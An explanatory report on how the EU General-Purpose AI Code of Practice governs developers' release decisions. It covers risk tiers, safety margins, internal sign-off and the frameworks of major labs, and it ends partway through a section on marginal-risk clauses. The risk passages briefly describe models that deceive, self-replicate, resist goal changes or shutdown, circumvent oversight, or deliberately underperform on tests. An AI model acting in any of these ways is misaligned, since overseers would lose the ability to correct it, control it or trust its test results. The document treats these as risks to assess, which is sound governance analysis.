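# Developers' release decisions and AI Office review under the safety chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

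## What does the safety chapter require, and of whom?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk" as the Act defines it.

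A company that signs the safety chapter promises to release a model only after judging its systemic risk acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for that judgement and reports the result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office does not approve the release beforehand. Some products, such as medicines, cannot be sold until a regulator approves them, while for others the maker declares that the product meets the rules and starts selling. The Code's procedure falls between these two, and its exact position depends first on what the law requires and then on what signing the Code adds.

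### The models and the duties

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but those with systemic risk are not.

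Under the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, a model can fall into the systemic-risk class in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) of the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

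The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a computer. This number is a proxy for capabilities, which a company has to test the model to learn, whereas it can work out its computing budget before training ends. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the field advances, but the FLOP figure changes only when the Commission amends it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

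Article 55(1) puts four further duties on the providers of these models:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
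- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

The legislators ask the provider to "assess and mitigate" risks, but these four points set no level at which a risk is too high for release and include no approval step. The rule that a company may go ahead only if it has judged the risk acceptable comes from the Code, which binds only its signatories.

### A code in place of a standard

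Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging codes of practice, which explain in practical terms how to meet the brief duties in Articles 53 and 55. Thirteen independent experts wrote this one with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Three working groups produced the safety chapter. Their chairs were Matthias Samwald, who researches AI in medicine in Vienna, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

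On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the whole Code to be an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the three chapters contain twelve commitments. Ten of them are in the safety chapter.

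A year later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the legal basis of that finding. The regulation amended the AI Act, chiefly to delay and simplify its rules on high-risk systems, and left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged but rewrote Article 56(6). Previously, the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding legal measure. It now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice", apparently a leftover from the older procedure. But recital 41 of the amending act, part of its explanatory preamble, states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

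### What a signature is worth

Some commentators write that signing the code gives a company a presumption of conformity. In EU product law, that term specifically means that authorities must treat a product as lawful until they show that it is not, if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical norm that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", as far as the standard covers the duties. The legislators attached this presumption to standards but not to codes. The two rules appear in consecutive sentences, which may be why they are confused. Article 53(4) repeats both rules for the duties that all general-purpose providers share.

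Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That disclaimer leaves room for a presumption of compliance, which an authority could rebut. Recital 41 of the European Union's amending act rules this out, stating that codes of practice "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital does not bind as an article does, but this one matches the wording of Article 55(2), and the legislators gave it as their reason for dropping the implementing act.

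Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the company still has to demonstrate it. Signing also has practical benefits. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and speaks of "increased trust" because they are open about their measures. If a company does not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will not necessarily treat that as a breach and will regard the company as acting in good faith. The Commission gave no end date for this leniency. A company can withdraw its signature at any time.

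A provider that has not signed the Code owes the same four duties under Article 55(1), but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission expects it to report its measures and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. The Code can therefore serve as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests than signatories for information, and for access so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations, throughout the model's life. The Commission says this is because it will know less about how they comply.

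### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the official list of signatories, which had 21 names in September 2026. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Unlike them, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

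Meta declined to sign the Code and is still not a signatory. Its most capable models are subject to Article 55 regardless, but the company has not promised under the Code to hold back a model whose risk it finds unacceptable.

On the day the Commission first published the list, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that it named some 26 companies. The list is now shorter, and the Commission's page does not explain why. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft appear on both versions.

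The safety chapter also applies to fewer companies than the number of signatories suggests. The European Commission describes it as relevant only to a "small number" of providers. A firm that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may sign the chapter, but must then name the models it will treat under the chapter's rules. The public list does not show which of the 21 signatories have a model with systemic risk, or which of the smaller firms signed the safety chapter.

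### The ten commitments

The chapter applies to models, not to the finished products that contain them. A signatory must still consider the software and computing resources around a model, as far as it can reasonably foresee them, because they change what the model can do. Samwald and colleagues also count the most advanced versions of a model and their counterparts with few or no safeguards, so a company cannot assess only the version that customers see.

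| No. | Commitment | What the signatory promises | Bears directly on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a company-wide document on how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risk | Yes |
| 2 | Risk identification | Find the systemic risks that stem from the model | |
| 3 | Risk analysis | Test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm | |
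| 4 | Risk acceptance | Set acceptance criteria, apply them, and decide whether to proceed | Yes |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Put appropriate safeguards on the model | |
| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access | |
| 7 | Model Report | Report the assessment of each model to the AI Office | Yes |
| 8 | Responsibility | Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company | Yes |
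| 9 | Serious incidents | Track, document and report them | |
| 10 | Documentation and transparency | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries | |

A release decision draws on Commitments 2, 3, 5 and 6, which cover what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what the company has done about it. Commitment 4 governs the decision itself. The company must complete the full assessment at least once before it places a model on the market, which means making the model available in the EU for the first time. If it does not find the risk acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess again. The company sets out its criteria in the Framework and its reasons in the Model Report, while Commitment 8 determines who inside the company oversees the process. Commitment 4 covers the development and use of a model as well as its release, so it can apply before any customer has used the model.

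Much of what the chapter requires depends on a few flexible terms. Mitigations must be "appropriate", which the drafters define as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Evaluations must be at least "state of the art", meaning at the forefront of research and practice and beyond "best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best method at the time, so the AI Office judges a company against a baseline set by the industry. The drafters avoided a fixed list of tests because it would have been outdated within months, but their wording leaves the signatory to make the first interpretation of nearly every requirement. Smaller companies get some relief, such as permission to put less detail in their Model Reports.

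### The risks that every signatory must assess

Developers must assess every model covered by the chapter for four risks. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents that a model helps cause. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

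For CBRN and cyber offence, the chapter includes cases in which a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. Assessing this requires a baseline of what people can already do without the model, as well as a test score.

A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a listed risk is systemic if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain. Every signatory must assess cyber offence, but each decides for itself whether a listed risk meets this definition,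 so two signatories with similar models could reach different conclusions on, say, mental health.

### When the rules apply

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission published the Code. The Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fine for these providers under Article 101(1) as 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million.

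The amending act of July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged, including the transition for older models in Article 111(3). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into line. A company that released one model in June 2025 and its successor that September therefore had to meet the Article 55 duties for the successor from the day of its release, but has until August 2027 to meet them for the older model.

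## How does a developer decide that a model's risk is acceptable?

A signatory decides by following a four-step cycle set out in Measure 1.2 ("measures" are the numbered requirements that make up each commitment). It identifies the systemic risks from its model, analyses each one, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The chemical, aviation and nuclear industries deal with very different hazards but settled on much the same steps, as Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explained in a talk on the chapter, *The EU Code of Practice* (2025).

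After the round that precedes release, the company must repeat the whole cycle if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, and normally every six months for its most capable models on the market. Between full rounds, it runs lighter tests, often automated, at "trigger points" set in its Framework, such as a given amount of training compute, a new stage of development or wider access for users. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, wrote a template for companies to adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It puts one trigger at every doubling of effective compute and another after each phase of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Depending on the results of the lighter tests, the company widens the assessment or runs the full cycle.

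### Identifying the risks

Besides the four risks that go into every assessment, the company has to look for others. It first lists candidates, and in doing so has to consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. It then examines whether the harm from each candidate could spread faster than anyone could respond, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a handful of people could cause it.

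The company also looks for the sources of each risk. The Code lists several, including a model's capabilities, its "propensities" (tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive) and its "affordances" (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as the tools it can use). A model that can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is more dangerous if it can also run that code on a live network.

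Under Measure 2.2, the company then writes scenarios that describe how each risk could turn into harm. In one of METR's examples, an AI system discovers several exploits comparable to those used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Someone packages them into a worm that spreads across critical systems and does billions in damage before defenders can respond. The company chooses the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as both are "appropriate".

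Campos considers this requirement one of the chapter's most important changes. He says almost no company except Meta had publicly described the scenarios behind its safety policy. Outsiders could see that a company had set a threshold for biological risk, but they could hardly argue that the threshold was too high or too low without knowing what the company wanted to prevent.

### Analysing and estimating them

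The company gathers some evidence that does not depend on the model by reviewing scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts and what competing models can do. It may also interview experts. It uses this material to design its tests of the model. The tests must be at least state of the art, and can include question sets, adversarial testing, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. The company must also test without a fixed script, to find unexpected abilities.

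A low score can mean that a model is weak or that the testers did not get the best out of it. Testers can raise a score considerably by giving the model better instructions, more tools or more computing time, which the drafters call "elicitation". The company's testers must be at least as skilled at this as the people who might misuse the model in the company's scenarios, and must give the model at least the tools it will have in ordinary use. The company must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days or more appropriate for most tests. If the decision will depend on safeguards, the company tests those too, including under attack.

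Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first, described later in this section, covers models similar to a "safe reference model". The second applies when the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company may then proceed without external evaluators, but it must treat the missing evidence as additional uncertainty when it judges the risk.

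The company then traces the pathways from model to harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. Campos gives the example of a 1% to 10% chance that, with certain safeguards in place, someone misuses the model to kill more than a thousand people. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, calls this step a major advance because companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk. But Measure 3.4 also accepts qualitative estimates, so a company may answer with a single word such as "moderate", which is much harder for anyone else to check than a range of percentages.

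### Setting the tiers

To judge whether the estimated risks are acceptable, the company applies criteria from its Framework. Measure 4.1 fixes the form of these criteria. For each identified risk, the company defines risk tiers, which are levels of systemic risk that a model reaches when it shows certain capabilities. The tiers must meet three conditions:

- the company defines them in terms of model capabilities, to which it may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics;
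- they are measurable;
- the model has not yet reached at least one of them.

A company may use other criteria for a risk that tiers do not suit, unless it is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. This could be awkward for harmful manipulation, which is one of the four. METR's template defines tiers for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but leaves the manipulation tier blank for the company to fill in.

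A tier can be measurable without being a percentage. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, gives three ways to express a threshold for finding software vulnerabilities: a test score, the number of flaws that a model finds from a given list, or performance at high-school level. Experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. In METR's template, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. According to Campos, no company had systematically announced in advance, for all its risks, the score at which it would stop.

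The company must always have a tier that its model has not reached, so that there is a threshold for more capable versions. METR points out that a company whose models have already reached its tier for chemical and biological weapons must therefore define a higher one. The company must also estimate in its Framework when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

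A model that reaches a tier can still be acceptable to release if its safeguards work well enough. The Framework outlines the safeguards that the company would need at each tier. For the cyber tier, METR suggests that the company check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, ban offenders, and filter harmful requests and answers. A model below the tier can be acceptable without these safeguards.

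The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge the model's overall risk, not only each risk on its own. METR notes that the drafters prescribed no method for this. One option it mentions is a ceiling, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another is to multiply the likelihood of each harm by its impact. One signatory may therefore add up its risks while another only checks that each stays below its own limit, as long as it can justify that approach.

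### Who decides what "acceptable" means

Samwald and colleagues do not define "acceptable". Their glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, which leaves the meaning of the word to the company. The company also decides where each tier begins. If one developer sets its cyber tier at 50% on some test and another at 70%, both have a measurable, capability-based tier. Each must justify how the criteria it chose ensure that the risk is acceptable.

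In other dangerous industries, a regulator or a standard often sets the limit. Papadatos gives the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This limit applies to the harm itself, whereas a capability tier covers only one of its causes. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management compares the severity and likelihood of harm with an explicit tolerable level, before and after safeguards, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds that trigger certain safeguards.

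The Code uses both risk estimates and capability thresholds but does not fully connect them. Under Measure 3.4, a signatory must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and it must consider that estimate when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But Measure 4.1 allows but does not require the signatory to build the estimate into its risk tiers, so it can set the limit of acceptable risk by capability alone. This matters because, according to METR, there is no clear mapping from test scores to real-world harm.

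Papadatos wants regulators to set explicit risk limits eventually, but he accepts that this is hard to do for all risks while AI risk management is so young. Aviation authorities can draw on long records of flights and accidents, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI models, so a numerical limit that the AI Office set in 2025 might have been arbitrary. However, a company that sets its own limit also profits from the release. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) reports that almost no provider had defined an acceptable level of risk, and it sees an obvious danger that commercial interests will prevail over caution.

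CSET nevertheless sees a real constraint in the requirement to define the criteria beforehand, because it stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before they decide on a release. The timing rules only partly support this view. A company must have confirmed its Framework through its own approval procedure at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. But it may update the Framework later, and Measure 1.3, which governs updates, requires a changelog explaining how and why the company changed the text but does not repeat the two-week rule. The Code therefore does not clearly forbid a company from raising a threshold shortly before a release, though the company has to record the change.

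More detailed guidance could narrow the company's discretion. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, examined over 40 regulatory documents, including the Code, and found detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but too little practical guidance on how to meet them. Measure 4.1 fits that description. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter asked the AI Office to complement the Code with continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

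### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires a company to add a safety margin when it compares a test score with a tier. The margin has to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past, and people may get around the safeguards or switch them off. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the drafters gave no minimum size or formula.

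Suppose a developer's Framework sets a cyber risk tier that begins when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer will not release a model that reaches this tier without special safeguards, which it has not built yet. Its new model solves 38% of the tasks. Because the developer relies on no safeguards, it needs allowances only for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. It adds both to the score and checks whether the total reaches 50%.

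| Invented case | Test score | Allowance for weak elicitation | Allowance for later improvements | Adjusted score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin | 38% | 8 points | 6 points | 52% | Fails |
| Narrow margin | 38% | 5 points | 3 points | 46% | Passes |
| Wide margin, errors treated as independent | 38% | 8 points | 6 points | 48% | Passes |

With the narrow margin, the developer may release the model now, but with the wide one it has to treat the model as if it had reached the tier and hold it back until the safeguards are ready. The model, the test and the tier are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the developer's choice of margin.

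The last row of the table shows that the method of calculation can decide whether the model passes. Simple addition assumes that both errors occur at full size together. A statistician might argue that the errors are independent and combine them as the square root of 8² + 6², which is 10 points instead of 14. The model then passes with the same allowances. Measure 4.1 does not settle which calculation is right.

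Evidence can still make some margins hard to defend. For example, a developer whose last three models each gained six points in the months after testing could not easily justify an allowance of three points. A developer can also reduce its uncertainty by testing more. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends tasks at the critical level of difficulty and within some margin of it, because they show how close a model has come to that level. The paper also argues that disagreements do far less damage while people are designing a test than when they are judging its final results. A developer that sets its margin before it sees the score avoids the suspicion that it chose the margin to fit the score. However, it reports the details of the margin for a particular model only later, in the Model Report.

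### Proceeding or holding back

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with a model if, after applying their criteria, they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The commitment also covers use, and the glossary counts use by the signatory itself, so the rule can apply to a model that only the company's own engineers work with.

Papadatos, however, lists internal models as a gap. He argues that the AI Act regulates only models on the EU market, so a model that a company trains and uses purely for its own research falls outside the Code. Measure 4.2 is consistent with his view if its references to development and use cover only models on their way to the market. The duty to notify the Commission of such models can also arise well before release. The Code is less clear about a model that the company never intends to sell. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must take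 into account the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", but the measure does not state that all three must apply to the same model.

The rule is also less strict during development. The company must run the full assessment before release, but during training it may rely on its lighter tests unless they give it a reason to do more. In practice, the duty to stop development depends on whether those tests, run at trigger points the company chose, detect a problem.

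A signatory must act not only when it finds a risk unacceptable but also when it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become so. In the invented example, the developer might plan to give its model better hacking tools next month, knowing that they would take it past 50%. It could not wait until then to respond, although the drafters did not define "soon". In either situation the company must ensure that the risk is acceptable, and will remain so, before it proceeds. It has to:

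- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability (through licences or usage rules, for example), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- put safety or security mitigations in place;
- identify and analyse the risks again and make a new acceptance determination.

The company itself judges which of the steps in the first point is necessary. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can shut off access within minutes. If it has published the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), it cannot retrieve the copies others have downloaded. For openly published models, the release decision therefore matters much more than any later recall. Under METR's template, a company would never openly publish a model that had reached its tier for chemical and biological weapons.

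The new round must start with identifying risks, because a safeguard can change them. Samwald and colleagues note that if developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour to make it behave better, they may find that behaviour harder to spot later. Safeguards can make a previously unacceptable model acceptable, and the company judges their success by its own criteria. Campos expects Measure 4.2 to stop companies from crossing a threshold with only improvised protections in place. But the Measure alone does not stop a company whose Framework treats such protections as sufficient, and the dispute is then about whether the Framework is adequate.

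The safety chapter does not say who must take the final decision, but Measure 8.1 gives an example of how to divide responsibilities. A committee of the board oversees risk management, while executives such as the head of research or of product manage the risks that their own work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or product development. This separation gives someone inside the company the standing to object, but not a veto. Companies may organise themselves differently if they assign the responsibilities clearly.

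### Models that resemble an accepted one

Appendix 2 offers a shortcut for a model that is no more dangerous than one already accepted. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. A model can serve as the reference if it has completed the full assessment, its developer has found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The AI Office need not have endorsed the report or finished reading it. The company must also know enough about the reference model, which the drafters assume it does for its own models, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

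A model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025 can also qualify without a completed assessment or a Model Report, although the other two conditions still apply. Because the transition for older models runs until August 2027, a company can for now judge a new model's safety against that of an older model it has never assessed under the Code.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could cause harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error, on relevant lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests). Third, the company knows of no difference between the models, for instance in architecture or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk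 materially. The company may disregard small capability gains that do not materially increase the risk, but it must include a sufficiently wide safety margin in these comparisons too.

Campos illustrates the purpose with Anthropic's Claude models, which come in large, medium and small versions called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, the company and outside testers can do most of the work on Opus and avoid repeating expensive work on the weaker models.

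The company still has to determine that the new model's risks are acceptable and justify the comparison in the Model Report. But if it decides that the model is similar enough on a given risk, it no longer needs independent external evaluators for that risk, either before release or for monitoring afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company may also skip the regular six-monthly update of its Model Report. The decision that a model is similar enough therefore removes an outside check on that decision, which rests on the company's own benchmarks and on differences it knows about.

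Small increases could also add up if each model served as the reference for the next. Appendix 2 does not address this directly, though a reference model must have completed the full process, and a model that skipped parts of the assessment arguably has not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a related danger, that the absolute level of risk can rise unnoticed when companies judge risk against a baseline that keeps moving.

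If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident casts doubt on its safety, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete every part of the assessment it skipped for the newer model. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime unless the company determines that its risks are no longer acceptable, in which case Measure 4.2 applies.

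## How have signatories made these decisions in practice?

The largest signatories had safety policies before the Code existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such policies with the Code's third draft. Once the Code was final, each company could turn its existing policy into a Framework or write a separate document for the EU.

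In May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. The new document is the public summary of OpenAI's EU Framework and also the safety document that California requires under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, from which the new document takes the parts that the law requires.

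Anthropic also keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025 for the California law. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a general company policy. So is Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which shares its name with OpenAI's document but appeared five months before the Code. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic may still have unpublished EU Frameworks, because signatories give their Frameworks to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary.

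| Company and policy | Tiers for one risk | Who signs off | What happens at the top tier | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber: three tiers. At the highest, a model attacks well-defended systems without human help | Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leadership decides, under the 2025 Preparedness Framework | No release unless safeguards bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | May give feedback on risks; no approval |
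| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons: the higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 version | No pledge to pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | No approval |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Cyber: one "critical capability level", for help with high-impact attacks | An internal governance body reviews the safety case | No external release until that body finds the safety case adequate | Google aims to inform authorities of serious unmitigated risks; no approval |
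| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Cyber: four levels, from low to critical | Executive officers or their delegates | Safeguards must reduce the risk to medium or low, or Microsoft pauses | No approval |

All four companies leave the final decision to their own staff. They differ most in how they treat a model that has reached the top tier. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make release depend on safeguards, whereas Anthropic's pledge to pause also depends on its position relative to its competitors.

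### OpenAI's Framework compared with the Code

OpenAI defines three cyber tiers by what a model could do for an attacker. A Tier 1 model provides roughly as much help as public sources already do, or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack given only a goal.

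Under Measure 4.1, tiers must be measurable. OpenAI states that it sets in advance the test results that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, but its public summary does not include those figures, so an outsider would need the full Framework to check its judgement. METR's template gives a success rate and a task length, so an outsider could repeat the test and compare the result.

OpenAI also holds that a low score on some tests can rule out that a model has reached a tier, but that a high score does not prove that it has. When a score is high, the company turns to slower evidence, such as expert testers, outside consultants and expensive third-party evaluations, and then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This lets the company correct for a badly designed test, but it also means a model can exceed the preset score without the company having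 to conclude that it reached the tier.

OpenAI's safety margin comes from how it interprets evidence, not from a percentage allowance like the one in the invented example above. It treats the capabilities testers draw out of a model in one round as the minimum the model has, because better tools may reveal more later. It also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This approach avoids false precision, but the size of the margin depends on how much doubt the company's staff need before they say they cannot rule a crossing out.

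In several places, OpenAI's public summary falls short of the Code:

- It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although Measure 4.1 requires them for all four mandatory risks. Nor does OpenAI estimate the probability and severity of this harm, as it does for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release is a better way to deal with manipulation than testing before release.
- It states that the company "may" seek input from independent third-party evaluators. Under the Code, the company must use them unless one of two exceptions applies.
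- It covers models that only OpenAI uses "in some cases", when the risk is that a model circumvents oversight, whereas Measure 4.2 also refers to development and use.
- It does not forecast when OpenAI's models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached.

The full Framework that the AI Office receives may fill some of these gaps, but probably not all of the gap on manipulation, because OpenAI says its approach there is still exploratory. OpenAI's technical argument is reasonable, since the effects of an influence campaign depend heavily on who runs it and how many people see it, but the Code makes no exception for manipulation.

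### Who decides and who checks

According to OpenAI's summary, a model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release, but the summary does not specify who approves it. OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for details. In the April 2025 version, a group of internal experts called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A board committee can reverse the decision.

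Measure 8.1 requires a company to divide the work around a release decision into four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

| Responsibility | Task | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages systemic risk | Committee of the board |
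| Ownership | Manages the risks that its own work creates | Heads of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Advises the owners, tracks the risks and challenges their judgement | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Checks whether the whole process is adequate and tells the board | Head of internal audit |

Suppose a head of product wants to release a model that comes close to the company's cyber risk tier. The head of product owns the risk and makes the case for release. The chief risk officer, who has no bonus or launch date at stake, may argue that the safety margin is too narrow. The auditor checks only whether the company followed its own Framework and whether the risk officer had the information and staff to object. The board committee hears from all three. Banks and other regulated industries separate these roles in a similar way, because people whose success depends on a product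 tend to underestimate its dangers.

The separation only works if the people who check have the means to do so. Under Measure 8.2, the company must give them staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk team that wants to repeat a test competes for the same chips as the researchers training the next model. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, which Kyrychenko and colleagues summarise as a balanced approach by those responsible for risk.

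The Commission published its study on 28 October 2026, more than a year after the duties took effect. It found that Measure 8.1 needed clarification more than the other two measures. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, and adds a detailed checklist for companies. It also confirms that a company must describe in its Framework how it allocates responsibilities, so the AI Office can examine the arrangement even when the public cannot.

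OpenAI's public description covers some of the four responsibilities better than others. Oversight lies with the board of OpenAI Ireland. This matters legally because that subsidiary provides the company's models in the EU, but its directors oversee models that the American parent group develops. The Safety Advisory Group fits the support and monitoring responsibility. For assurance, OpenAI mentions only regular legal and compliance reviews, and names neither a chief risk officer nor an internal audit team for systemic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, includes both among its criteria, along with a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk.

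### When a rival has already released a similar model

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without adequate protection. The AI Office and signatories call these provisions marginal-risk clauses because the developer assesses how much risk its model would add to what already exists, rather than the risk it would pose if no comparable model existed.

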